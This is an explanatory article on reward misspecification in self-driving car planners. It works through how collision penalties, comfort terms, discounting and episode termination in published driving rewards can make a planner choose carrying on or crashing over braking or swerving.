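# Reward misspecification in self-driving car planning: why an objective that ignores evasive action can produce unsafe behaviour

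## What a driving planner optimises and what counts as evasive action

Reward misspecification in a self-driving car is a mismatch between the score that the car's planner maximises and what the people the car should serve would call good driving. The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. It scores a set of possible trajectories, each a sequence of positions and speeds over time, and passes on the one with the best score. The formula or trained model that produces the scores is the objective, which engineers write or train in advance. If they penalise hard braking too heavily or a crash too lightly, the planner can work as designed and still hold its speed when it should brake.

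### One planning cycle

Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h in a town when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead. Perception software uses data from the cameras and other sensors to list the objects around the car, including the pedestrian's position and walking speed. Prediction software forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then generates candidate plans, such as carrying on, braking gently, braking hard or steering around the pedestrian. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop the car, so the car would reach the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. Hard braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in about 12 metres. These figures exclude the short delay before the brakes take effect. The objective reduces such differences to one score per candidate, and the controller turns the plan with the best score into steering, throttle and brake commands. A fraction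 of a second later the cycle repeats with new sensor data, so the car rarely follows more than the start of any one plan.

PDM-Closed, a research planner, follows this pattern closely. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), it selects a centreline to follow, forecasts its surroundings, creates a varied set of proposals, simulates and scores them, and picks one. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a hybrid version, which adds a learned correction to only the later part of the path, came first among 25 teams in the 2023 challenge on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving data.

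A modular driving system has separate stages. Its main weakness, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), is that an error in one stage passes to the next. An end-to-end system instead learns to go from sensor data to driving without explicit intermediate stages, but somebody still has to choose an objective for its training.

### Cost, reward and learned score

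The oldest way to give a planner an objective is to write a cost function by hand. Engineers list what the car should avoid and assign each item a numerical penalty, and the planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest total.

Reinforcement learning puts the same kind of function to work earlier, during training. The car's software practises, usually in a simulator. At each time step it observes the state of the road, takes an action and receives a reward. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is the return:

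G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here τ is the trajectory, and R is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in the next state. A car that earns 1 point for each of five seconds of progress and loses 3 for one moment of hard braking has a return of 2. Because traffic is unpredictable, training maximises the expected return, the average over what might happen. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so minimising cost is the same as maximising reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes this relationship in a table of equivalent terms from different fields.

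Whether a planner's objective is applied during training or while driving makes a practical difference. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that use the open-source simulator CARLA and found that over 80% rely on model-free methods, which learn from experience without building a model of how the surroundings respond. The resulting policy, the trained rule that maps what the car observes to what it does, doesn't simulate candidate trajectories on the road. It repeats the behaviour that the reward favoured in training, including any bad behaviour caused by a flaw in the reward. With a cost function, an engineer can at least print the scores and see which term decided the choice.

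Designers can also learn the scores from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm takes recordings of expert driving and infers a reward, or the weights on its terms, that would explain them. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes a related method that placed second on the overall leaderboard of the nuPlan challenge. Its network produced a heatmap of where the car should be at each future moment, and a further stage adjusted the resulting trajectory so that the car could physically drive it and would not hit anything. A heatmap like this favours some trajectories over others much as a cost function does, but no one has written down the reasons for those preferences. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few emergencies, so a score learned from them is probably based on few examples of situations that call for evasive action.

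All of these objectives rank trajectories, and any of them can get the ranking wrong. Abouelazm and colleagues studied rewards, but they stress that the limitations they found apply equally to the objective functions in modular planners. A better optimiser does not correct a wrong ranking, because it only finds the top-ranked trajectory more reliably.

### The usual terms

Most driving objectives use the same few terms. The table lists how designers measure each one, based on the review by Abouelazm and colleagues. The last column shows how a hard brake or a swerve affects the score.

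| Term | How designers usually measure it | Effect of a hard brake or swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance travelled in the step, a bonus at the destination, or a small penalty for each step that passes | Braking lowers the score |
| Speed | Gap between the car's speed and a target, often the speed limit | Braking lowers the score |
| Comfort | Acceleration, braking, jerk (how fast the acceleration changes), steering angle | Both lower the score |
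| Lane position | Reward for staying in the lane or near its centre | Swerving lowers the score |
| Distance to others | Gap to the nearest vehicle, or time to collision | Usually raises the score |
| Collision | A fixed penalty if the car hits something, zero otherwise | Raises the score if the manoeuvre prevents the hit |

Time to collision is how long two road users have before they collide if both keep their present course and speed. A common reward term based on it applies no penalty while that time is above a threshold. Below the threshold, the penalty is inversely proportional to the time left, so it is twice as large at one second as at two.

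The collision penalty is the amount the objective subtracts when the car hits something. The manoeuvre charge is the total it subtracts for an evasive action through its comfort, lane, control and progress terms. Much of what can go wrong depends on the relative size of these two amounts.

That relation depends on how the designer combines the terms. Most of the publications in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues simply add them up, which leaves safety with no priority over progress. Others give each term a weight:

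r = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

Weighting the terms helps, but they are still combined into one score, so enough discomfort or delay can outweigh a crash. Two of the reviewed publications penalise hard braking itself, which the reviewers warn may conflict with safety. Nine leave comfort out. That removes part of the penalty for manoeuvring, but Knox and colleagues note that an objective gives no weight to whatever it omits, and a car with no comfort term may learn to lurch in ordinary traffic.

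Knox and colleagues found a published reward that penalises changing lanes. Its designers presumably wanted calm driving, but the penalty would also discourage the car from moving over to give more room to a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

### Evasive action

Evasive action means braking, steering or accelerating harder than in ordinary driving, to prevent a collision or make it less severe. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The system must carry one out when gentler braking cannot avoid a collision. A car braking at exactly 5 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 130 metres from 130 km/h, so at the higher speed a stationary obstacle first detected at 100 metres already requires an emergency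 manoeuvre.

The system may brake as hard as the car can, take other evasive action such as steering, or do both. It may steer across a lane marking only if it has enough information about what is in front, beside and behind, will not cause a collision with someone else, and crossing is at least as safe as braking, for other road users as well as for the occupants. The provisions on emergency manoeuvres do not mention accelerating. Accelerating is probably the least common of the three forms, but a car halfway across a junction with a lorry coming from the side may have no better option.

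The same United Nations regulation caps braking at 2 m/s² when the car slows during a lane change into a regular lane, but lifts the cap when the car has to avoid or soften an imminent collision. A weighted sum of comfort and safety terms has no such exception unless a designer adds one. Without it, the comfort term subtracts as many points for braking hard in front of a child as for braking equally hard on an empty road.

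The 5 m/s² figure is a useful convention, not a law for every self-driving car. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exclude lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from the scope of the old one.

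An emergency manoeuvre can avoid a collision or reduce its severity. If the pedestrian is 10 metres ahead instead of 25, a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop in time even if it brakes at 8 m/s². Braking still reduces the impact speed to about 21 km/h, which leaves the car with about a sixth of its original kinetic energy. The definition of an emergency manoeuvre in Regulation 157 covers both purposes, and a separate United Nations regulation on driver assistance also distinguishes between them.

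### Misspecification and three other causes of the same crash

An objective is misspecified when it ranks trajectories differently from the people it should serve, who include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, regulators and the wider public. Knox and colleagues observe that the weight each group's interests deserve can vary with the car and the place. In an emergency stop, the passengers feel the jolt while the pedestrian gets most of the benefit. But hardly anyone would prefer hitting a pedestrian to braking hard, so we can recognise that an objective that ranks the collision higher is misspecified without deciding exactly how much weight each group's interests deserve.

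A crash alone does not prove that the objective was at fault. If the car hits the pedestrian without braking, any of four failures could explain it:

- Perception missed the pedestrian, so carrying on looked harmless.
- Prediction got the path wrong, for instance by forecasting that the pedestrian would wait at the kerb.
- The optimiser, which searches for the best trajectory, never tried the one that would have worked.
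- The objective gave the evasive trajectory a worse score than the one that ended in the crash.

Only the last of these is misspecification. An engineer can check for it by supplying the correct object, the correct forecast and the evasive trajectory by hand, then comparing the scores for evading and continuing on course. If continuing still scores better, improving the sensors will not fix the problem.

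*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* tests how much the other parts of PDM-Closed matter by removing them one at a time, without changing what counts as good driving. The planner scored lower in simulated traffic that reacts to the car when it lost either the proposals that shift the car sideways or the range of speed proposals. Its performance dropped significantly without the forecast.

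*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) later tested PDM-Closed in rare and difficult situations. It had the best overall score, but only 42%, and with jaywalkers it did worse than IDM, the simple car-following rule on which it builds. The paper points to the planner's short horizon, since it evaluates possible speeds over only the next 2.0 seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers 28 metres in that time, less than the 32 metres it needs for a gentle stop. The planner therefore predicts no collision with a person standing in the road 30 metres ahead, whichever candidate it evaluates, and by the time it does predict one, gentle braking is too late.

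This fits better with the optimiser's failures than with flaws in the objective, because looking further ahead would fix it without changing any term or weight. It could still be called a flaw in the objective, since the sum leaves out a crash in the third second. In another scenario from the same test, PDM-Closed avoided a collision by going around the pedestrians at high speed. That was a successful evasion only in the narrowest sense, and the pedestrians would probably have preferred a different manoeuvre.

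### Valuing a manoeuvre through its results

A sound objective need not mention evasive action. Knox and colleagues repeat standard advice from artificial intelligence textbooks, which is to measure the outcomes you want and leave the means to the optimiser. If the collision penalty is large enough, an objective with no term for swerving still ranks a swerve that prevents a crash above a smooth drive into one, because the swerve avoids the penalty.

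Knox and colleagues give the example of an objective that penalises fuel use. This penalty discourages all acceleration, including acceleration that would avoid a collision. They argue that this does almost no harm if the designer has weighted fuel correctly, because avoiding a crash is worth far more than the fuel it uses. Fuel and comfort terms are both reasonable to include, but they can make the planner unsafe when the collision penalty is too small relative to them.

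An objective "ignores evasive action" when it gives neither the manoeuvre nor the harm it prevents enough weight to offset the penalty for manoeuvring. A bonus for swerving could offset this penalty, but it would be a shaping reward, which rewards behaviour thought to lead to good outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. A planner could therefore also collect the bonus by swerving on an empty road.

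## How the objective chooses between braking, swerving and carrying on

When a planner compares carrying on with evading, it compares two expected costs. Let p₀ be the probability of a collision if the car carries on and p₁ the probability if it evades. Let K be the collision penalty and M the manoeuvre charge. Carrying on costs p₀K on average, and evading costs p₁K + M. The planner evades only if

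(p₀ − p₁) × K > M

The planner chooses a manoeuvre only if it reduces the probability of a collision by more than M/K, where M is the penalty for the manoeuvre and K is the penalty for a collision. Only this ratio matters, so doubling every weight in the objective doesn't change the planner's choice. The condition assumes that every collision has the same fixed penalty, so it doesn't reward braking that only makes an unavoidable impact less severe.

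### Stopping for an object 20 metres ahead

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when an object appears 20 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² stops it in about 1.9 seconds and 14 metres. Suppose the objective includes a penalty of 0.5 times the deceleration squared for every second of braking. That is 32 points per second, so the total penalty for stopping is 60 points.

The planner has to estimate the chance that carrying on would end in a collision, since the object might be a plastic bag or a pedestrian who is about to step back. If braking removes the risk, p₁ is zero and the condition becomes p₀ > 60/K. With a collision penalty of 100, the car brakes only if the estimated chance of a collision is above 60%. With a penalty of 10,000, the threshold is 0.6%. This threshold is the objective's indifference point, the collision probability at which braking and carrying on score equally.

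With the smaller penalty, a car that estimates a 50% chance of hitting a pedestrian will hold its speed, even though every component is working. The planner has correctly calculated that an expected loss of 50 is better than a certain loss of 60.

The example leaves out reaction time and lost progress. The car has 6 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.4 seconds, so it can't stop in time if full braking is delayed any longer than that. This makes a high threshold worse than it looks, because the estimated probability may take several planning cycles to climb from 40% to 70% as the pedestrian keeps walking, and the 0.4 seconds may be gone by the time it passes 60%.

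A squared penalty also has the benefit of rewarding early braking. Under this formula, the penalty for a complete stop is 0.5 × deceleration × initial speed, so gentler stops are penalised less. If the planner detects the object from 40 metres, it can stop at 2.8 m/s² for a penalty of 21 points. The penalty is most harmful when the hazard appears late. At 20 metres, the gentlest braking that stops the car in time is 5.6 m/s², which incurs 42 points and leaves no gap between the car and the object.

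### Adding a swerve

Suppose the car could also steer around the object. The penalty is 10 points for steering and 30 for leaving the lane, and the swerve has a 5% chance of hitting something else. The expected penalty for swerving is therefore 40 + 0.05K.

| Choice | Expected cost if K = 100 | Expected cost if K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on, with collision probability p | 100p | 10,000p |
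| Brake at 8 m/s² | 60 | 60 |
| Swerve | 45 | 540 |

With the smaller collision penalty, the car carries on until the probability reaches 45% and then swerves. It never brakes at 8 m/s², although that is the only one of the three options that removes the risk. With the larger penalty, it brakes above 0.6% and never swerves. Braking and swerving have the same total penalty at K = 400, so a collision penalty that is too small can also make the car choose the wrong evasive manoeuvre. Raising the lane-departure penalty from 30 to 60 would make the car brake instead of swerve in the first column, but only once the probability passed 60%.

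### What goes into the manoeuvre charge

Some designers penalize deceleration directly. Delavari and colleagues describe the usual braking term as a penalty for unnecessary or hard braking, though some designers instead reward timely braking. When a van at a side road has a 30% chance of pulling out, a penalty that depends only on deceleration can keep the car at full speed until the van moves.

A jerk penalty is largest at the start of an emergency stop. If the car in the example takes 0.2 seconds to build up to 8 m/s², it stops in under 16 metres. If it takes a full second, it needs about 21 metres and hits the object at roughly 16 km/h. The total squared jerk penalty is five times as large for the quick start as for the slow one. The comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) subtracts squared jerk from its car-following reward,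 alongside a separate collision penalty.

Penalties for steering effort discourage quick steering, such as the sharp turn a car needs when a cyclist falls in front of it. Lane-centring terms usually apply at every time step, so a car is penalised for as long as it leaves extra room for a wobbling cyclist. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving into an empty lane when traffic ahead stops suddenly and a lorry is close behind, though doing so may be safer than braking hard. A penalty for leaving the road likewise discourages steering onto a clear verge when an oncoming car drifts across the centre line.

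Lost progress is easy to overlook because it appears as a reward for driving rather than a penalty for braking. If the car in the 20-metre example also earns 1 point per metre travelled, stopping adds 14 points to the penalty for braking, because the car covers 14 metres instead of 28. Every second it then stands still adds another 15. If it waits three seconds for the pedestrian to cross, the total penalty reaches 119. With a collision penalty of 100, the car would carry on even if it were certain to hit the pedestrian, unless a collision also made it lose the progress it would have made afterwards.

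### A city-driving reward from 2022

In *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving*, Gao, Mu and colleagues (2022) trained a car in the CARLA simulator, giving it a reward ten times a second.

| Event or quantity | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Collision | −200 |
| Forward speed | +1 for each m/s |
| Speed above 8 m/s | −10 |
| Distance from the lane centre | −1 for each metre |
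| More than 2 metres from the lane centre | a further −1 |
| Steering angle α, in radians | −5α² |
| Lateral acceleration | −0.2 × \|α\| × speed² |
| Within 8 metres of the vehicle ahead, with the brake below 0.7 | −10 |
| Every step | −0.1 |

The objective has no term for deceleration or jerk, so braking lowers the score almost entirely through lost speed. At 8 m/s the car earns about 80 points a second. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes one second and loses 40 points, and standing still for two more seconds loses another 160. The total loss of 200 points equals the collision penalty.

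On those numbers the car would hardly ever stop and wait. But a collision also ends the run, so the car loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1% less than the one before. With that discount, uninterrupted driving at 8 m/s is worth up to about 790 points. A collision therefore loses the car nearer 990 points than 200, and the threshold for the three-second stop falls to roughly 20%, which is still a high probability of hitting somebody.

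The penalty for failing to brake close to the vehicle ahead changes this. Inside 8 metres, the car loses 10 points per step if it doesn't brake hard, and it can gain at most 8 from speed. Hard braking therefore scores higher on those two terms alone, whatever the chance of a collision. However, Gao and colleagues measure the distance between the centres of the vehicles. For two cars 4.5 metres long, 8 metres between centres leaves a gap of only 3.5 metres, and stopping from 8 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 4 metres. A car that waited for the penalty to start would hit a stationary vehicle. Since training maximises the whole return, the car can learn to slow down earlier and stay more than 8 metres away. The penalty applies only to the vehicle in front, so it does nothing for a pedestrian stepping out from the side. It also penalises harmless creeping in a queue.

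Gao and colleagues say they made the collision penalty large so that the car can leave its lane to avoid a crash. The listed penalties, 1 point against 200, support that. But straying more than 2 metres from the lane centre also ends the run, with the same loss of future reward as a collision. Moving over by one metre loses a few points per step, while moving over by three can lose hundreds. If both would avoid the crash, the car should normally choose the smaller movement, or stop. The full penalty for a manoeuvre therefore depends on the rules for ending a run as well as the printed weights.

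In tests on random stretches of road, the trained car collided in 14% of runs, compared with 29% for an earlier learning method that Gao and colleagues used as a baseline. The difference came from how the systems learned, so the reward can't explain all of the baseline's crashes.

### When leaving the road costs more than hitting a car

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) subtract 15 points if the car leaves the road, 10 if it hits another vehicle, and 15 if it hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They add 25 points if it reaches its destination. Smaller terms reward progress and keeping to a desired speed, and penalise jerk.

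When a car can avoid a certain collision with another vehicle only by driving onto a clear verge, leaving the road still scores 5 points lower than colliding. Both events end the run, so future rewards don't change this ranking. If a pedestrian is in the way instead, the penalties for hitting them and for leaving the road are equal, and any extra jerk from evading would tip the choice towards hitting the pedestrian. A penalty for leaving the road is reasonable, since there may be a ditch or people on the pavement, but the flat 15-point penalty is the same for an empty verge as for a crowded pavement.

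This is only half of the objective, however. Li and Okhrin also calculate a safety cost for the risk to everyone nearby. They multiply the probability of each collision by an estimate of its harm, then combine the average risk, the inequality between people's risks and the worst possible harm. Training has to keep the total cost below a limit while maximising the reward. It does this with a multiplier, λ, which rises for as long as the cost is over the limit. The evasion condition becomes

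(p₀ − p₁) × K + λ × (fall in safety cost) > M

Driving onto an empty verge does not increase the risk of a collision with another road user, so a large enough λ reverses the order of the two penalties. The final value of λ determines whether this happens in a particular emergency. The limit applies to the expected total over a run, so it doesn't guarantee the right choice in every emergency.

The safety cost greatly reduced the risk to others in 75 unseen scenarios built from real traffic recordings. The agent trained on the reward alone imposed an average risk of 0.398, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the safety cost to the reward as an ordinary penalty cut this to 0.158. The full system reached 0.071 at the strictest limit, but it also used a training method that revisits rare, high-risk moments more often. Without that method, the constrained system scored 0.165, no better than the ordinary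 penalty, so a constraint seems to help little if the car rarely practises the situations in which it applies.

These figures make the full system look somewhat better than it is, because Li and Okhrin measured the same kind of risk they had trained it to reduce. The collisions are more direct evidence, though there are few of them. In four scenarios chosen for closer study, the agent trained on the reward alone crashed twice and the full system did not crash. The 15 and the 10 therefore don't show that the whole objective is unsafe, but it would be a mistake to reuse them without the safety cost.

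A reward table in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts the penalties in the opposite order. Its base penalty is 5 for a collision, 1.2 for leaving the road and 1 for invading another lane. On those values alone, leaving the road is worthwhile if it lowers the collision probability by more than 24 percentage points. The table also gives a reward of 2.75 for braking when there is an obstacle ahead. This directly offsets the penalty for manoeuvring, but if the car can collect it twice on the same approach, the total of 5.5 exceeds the base penalty for a collision.

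### Small comfort terms and a large speed term

In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) kept the weights on comfort terms small so that the car could still manoeuvre. Their freeway reward gives a collision a weight of 20, and changes of speed and changes of lane a weight of 0.01 each.

The speed term works against this by subtracting half the square of the gap between actual and desired speed, once a second. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² for three seconds from its desired speed, the comfort penalty is 0.12 points, but the speed penalty is 28.

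In this reward, a "collision" includes getting closer to the vehicle ahead than a minimum safe distance. At that distance the collision and proximity terms together subtract 21, which is less than the penalty for three seconds of braking. The proximity penalty then grows exponentially as the gap shrinks, which should discourage contact. A lane change subtracts only 0.01, so the reward strongly favours changing lanes over slowing down, which is fine on an empty freeway but much less so in dense traffic.

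Makantasis and colleagues found the weights by trial and error. They avoided a very small speed weight because it would make the car drive very slowly or stop. Gao and colleagues kept their lane-departure penalty low because, when it was excessive, the car tended to wait for the run to end instead of driving. The freeway car could not have learned to make an emergency stop with any choice of weights, because it could brake at no more than 2 m/s².

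### Why designers keep these terms

Comfort is the most common reason to penalise acceleration, jerk or steering. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) penalises both acceleration and jerk to make stop-and-go traffic smoother and more pleasant. Li and Okhrin cite 1 m/s² as a generally comfortable acceleration and 2 m/s² as tolerable, so a passenger would notice a car that often braked at 8 m/s². Smooth control is a related reason, because a policy trained without a steering or jerk term may switch rapidly between commands that earn almost the same reward.

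Penalising manoeuvres also makes the car respond less to false alarms, which are predicted collisions that would not have happened. If the objective favours hard braking whenever the collision probability is above 0.6%, a car with accurate estimates will brake hard even for hazards that turn out to be harmless more than 99 times in 100. With a threshold of 60%, it will brake hard only for hazards that are harmless at most 40 times in 100, but it will fail to brake for many hazards that do lead to collisions. Changing the weights reduces one of these errors but increases the other, while better perception and prediction can reduce both.

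Comfort and progress terms do little harm when they are small enough to decide only between equally safe options. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) uses small penalties for jerk and lateral acceleration, alongside a proximity penalty that grows with the square of the intrusion into a safe margin. The comfort penalties can then favour the smoother of two safe plans, but are unlikely to outweigh the penalty for a close approach to another car. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), which deals with a skidding car, distance from obstacles has a weight of 0.8, while progress and an auxiliary term have weights of 0.2 each. If all three terms span the same range, a full-range change in the distance term outweighs full-range changes in the other two combined.

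Capping the comfort penalty also helps. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) divides acceleration, steering rate and jerk by their maximum values and averages the three. If we read these as magnitudes, the penalty is two-thirds of a point for the first step of full braking, from acceleration and jerk, and one-third for each later step at constant deceleration. An engineer can therefore calculate the largest possible comfort penalty for a stop and set the collision penalty well above it. The comfort penalty still grows with every step, and the calculation must also include lost progress.

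Such a calculation covers only the situations the engineer thought of. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes reward design as a repeated process in which designers balance safety, efficiency, comfort and the law, then revise the balance when a new situation produces bad driving. A weight that produces sensible driving in a hundred ordinary scenes may never have been tested in an emergency where the manoeuvre penalty was close to the expected collision penalty.

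## What collision penalties leave out: severity, delay and other drivers' reactions

A larger collision penalty would correct most of the bad choices in the previous section, but it does not help once the car can no longer avoid the impact. It is also unreliable when the crash is several seconds away or when the planner predicts that another driver will prevent it.

### Braking before an unavoidable impact

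If the same car is travelling at 15 m/s but the object is 10 metres ahead instead of 20, braking at 8 m/s² can't stop the car in time. It does cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s, leaving the car with 29% of its kinetic energy, and that reduction could easily decide whether a pedestrian survives. The braking lasts 0.87 seconds, so at the earlier rate of 32 points a second, the braking penalty is 28 points.

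In this example, a collision is certain whether or not the car brakes. With a fixed collision penalty of 100, carrying on scores −100 and braking scores −128, so the planner does not brake. Raising the penalty to 10,000 changes the scores to −10,000 and −10,028, so braking still scores 28 lower. The evasion condition depends on how much a manoeuvre reduces the probability of a collision, and braking does not reduce it here.

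Abouelazm and colleagues cite 12 publications that use a fixed collision penalty, and point out that such a penalty is the same for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers vary the penalty depending on who the car hits. Li and Okhrin do this, but their penalties don't depend on speed, so only the separate safety cost in their design could reward braking that makes a crash less severe.

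The obvious remedy is a penalty that grows with the impact speed v, in m/s. The table compares five versions, each set to subtract 100 points for an impact at 15 m/s.

| Collision penalty | Cost of carrying on | Cost of braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 100 | 100 | 100 + 28 = 128 |
| Half fixed: 50 + 3.33v | 100 | 77 + 28 = 105 |
| 40% fixed: 40 + 4v | 100 | 72 + 28 = 100 |
| Proportional to speed: 6.67v | 100 | 54 + 28 = 82 |
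| Proportional to energy: 0.44v² | 100 | 29 + 28 = 57 |

Braking at 8 m/s² loses 4 points for every m/s of speed it removes but reduces the half-fixed collision penalty by only 3.3. Gentler braking loses fewer points per m/s, so a planner with the half-fixed penalty would score best by braking at about 3.5 m/s² and hitting the object at roughly 12 m/s. With the energy-based penalty, full braking scores best.

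*Balancing Progress and Safety* also uses the half-fixed form, but its weights favour braking much more strongly. Its reward multiplies the collision penalty by 50 and the comfort term by only 0.0625. Slowing from the car's top speed of 6 m/s to 3 m/s before an impact reduces the collision penalty by 12.5 points, as much as the comfort term can contribute over 200 steps.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) train cars by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with copies of the same policy driving all the moving cars. Hitting another vehicle subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in m/s and C varies between 0 and 1 from car to car. Accelerating or braking above 3 m/s² also brings a comfort penalty of up to 0.01 for each step of a tenth of a second. The hardest braking command, 4 m/s², reduces speed by 0.4 m/s per step. Before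 an unavoidable crash, each step of that braking lowers the collision penalty by 0.04 if C is 1, which is four times the largest comfort penalty. If C is below 0.25 and the comfort penalty is at its maximum, the car gains nothing by braking that hard. Sisask and colleagues deliberately chose the range of C so that some simulated drivers would largely ignore collisions, and they tested the trained policy with every coefficient at its maximum.

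Abouelazm and colleagues also describe a penalty proportional to v² + 0.5, which closely follows kinetic energy. Two of the publications they reviewed calculate the penalty from collision damage, which a simulator can supply but is extremely hard to work out on a real road.

A penalty proportional to energy can be too small at low speed. In the table's version, nudging a pedestrian at 1 m/s incurs less than half a point, which is less than the penalty for almost any manoeuvre. This is a good reason to keep a fixed part. A designer can add the energy-based part to it instead of splitting the same 100 points between them. With 100 points for each part, carrying on incurs a penalty of 200 and full braking 157.

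The published formulas also base the penalty on the car's own speed, which can be a poor measure of severity. A car at 15 m/s that touches the back of a lorry travelling at 14 m/s receives the same penalty as one that hits a wall at 15 m/s. If a lorry is about to hit the car from the side, the penalty favours slowing down, even when accelerating would move the passengers away from the point of impact. The relative speed of the two vehicles would be a better measure.

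### Crashes that are several seconds away

A discount factor, such as the 0.99 that Gao and colleagues used, shrinks a penalty with every step of delay. With ten steps a second, a crash three seconds away is 30 steps away. If the discount factor is γ, a penalty of 100 counts now as

100 × γ³⁰

That is about 74 points with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 4 with a factor of 0.9. The planner discounts the penalty for braking much less, because braking starts immediately.

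In the 20-metre example, the car would hit the object after 1.3 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 25 points for the crash and 28 for a full stop at 8 m/s². Hard braking therefore scores worse even when the collision is certain, although a gentler stop that started at once would still score better than carrying on. With a factor of 0.99, the penalties are 87 and 55, and the car brakes hard once the collision probability passes 63%, compared with 60% without discounting.

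A larger penalty can offset the discount for a crash a given number of seconds away, but the discounted penalty still shrinks quickly for later crashes. At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 10,000 counts as 424 points for a crash three seconds away and 18 for one six seconds away. The discount over a given time also depends on the length of a step. If an engineer switches a simulator from ten steps a second to 50 and leaves the factor at 0.99, a penalty of 100 for a crash three seconds away falls from 74 points to 22.

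Some planners directly reduce the penalty for later crashes. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner that simulates sequences of actions and divides the collision penalty by the number of steps before the crash. A penalty of 100 therefore counts as 3.3 if the crash is 30 steps ahead. According to the paper, later collisions are less likely to happen in practice. This makes sense for a moving car, which may change course, but not for a parked lorry, which will still be there in three seconds. If the forecast already includes the probability of a collision, the planner also accounts for the same uncertainty twice. The design partly compensates with a separate term that encourages safe gaps between vehicles.

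A short planning horizon has a similar effect, but with a sudden cut-off. PDM-Closed plans only two seconds ahead, so it would not count a crash in the third second, however large the penalty. A time limit on training runs can likewise leave out crashes that would happen just after a run ends. Sisask and colleagues, whose runs last 20 to 40 seconds, avoid this by adding a learned estimate of the reward that would have followed, so a likely crash just after the end can still lower the score.

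### When a crash ends the episode

Delavari and colleagues list nearly 60 papers that end the episode (one training run) at a collision. Ending the episode discourages crashing if the car would probably earn more reward by continuing to drive, as with Gao and colleagues' reward. If continuing would probably bring mostly penalties, the car can avoid them by crashing.

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road and the objective subtracts 0.5 points for every tenth of a second that the car stands still. Without discounting, the car loses 300 points by waiting a minute. It loses only 100 by driving into the tree, which ends the episode, so crashing scores better. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem, using a blocked-road example from Knox and colleagues. A discount factor of 0.99 happens to prevent the crash here, because the total penalty for waiting then never exceeds 50 points, even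 if the car waits forever.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* applies no penalty when a run exceeds its time limit, because a car may need to wait a long time at a junction. But its speed term subtracts 0.125 points for each step at a standstill, which after 200 steps equals the 25-point penalty for the slowest possible crash. A crash also forfeits the reward for arriving, worth up to 50 points, so waiting should usually score better unless the blockage looks permanent. Delavari and colleagues also list 11 papers that end the episode when the car stands still for too long, commonly after 30 to 60 seconds. If the expected future rewards are positive, this gives the car an incentive to move before the time runs out, whether or not the road is clear.

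If the episode continues after a crash, a car can't escape later penalties by crashing. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) subtract 0.75 points for each collision and add 1 point for reaching the goal, so a car can collect several penalties in one run. But a car that crashes once and still reaches its goal finishes with 0.25 points, which is more than the zero it would get by waiting safely until time runs out.

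That ranking is wrong, but it seems to have caused few problems in the tests. On 10,000 unseen scenes, about 99.8% of cars reached their goals and 0.44% collided. The goals came from recordings of human drivers who had all arrived within nine seconds, so a car rarely had to choose between arriving and avoiding a crash. A road that stays blocked would be a much harder test of this reward.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that crashes stops where it is, continues to receive observations and becomes an obstacle for the other cars. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) includes a separate penalty for early termination, which should make a deliberate crash less attractive. Ending a run is a weak deterrent if the car has no more reward to gain. *CaRL* (2025), which trains a planner with a simple reward, acknowledges a case in which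 the reward gives the car no feedback, so the car has no incentive to avoid the penalties that end a run.

### Learning only from contact

A penalty that applies only on contact gives the same score to a car that passes a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare and one that leaves two metres. If the closer pass leads to a crash once in 1,000 times, a penalty of 100 lowers its expected return by 0.1 points per pass. The training algorithm may need many thousands of passes to detect this difference.

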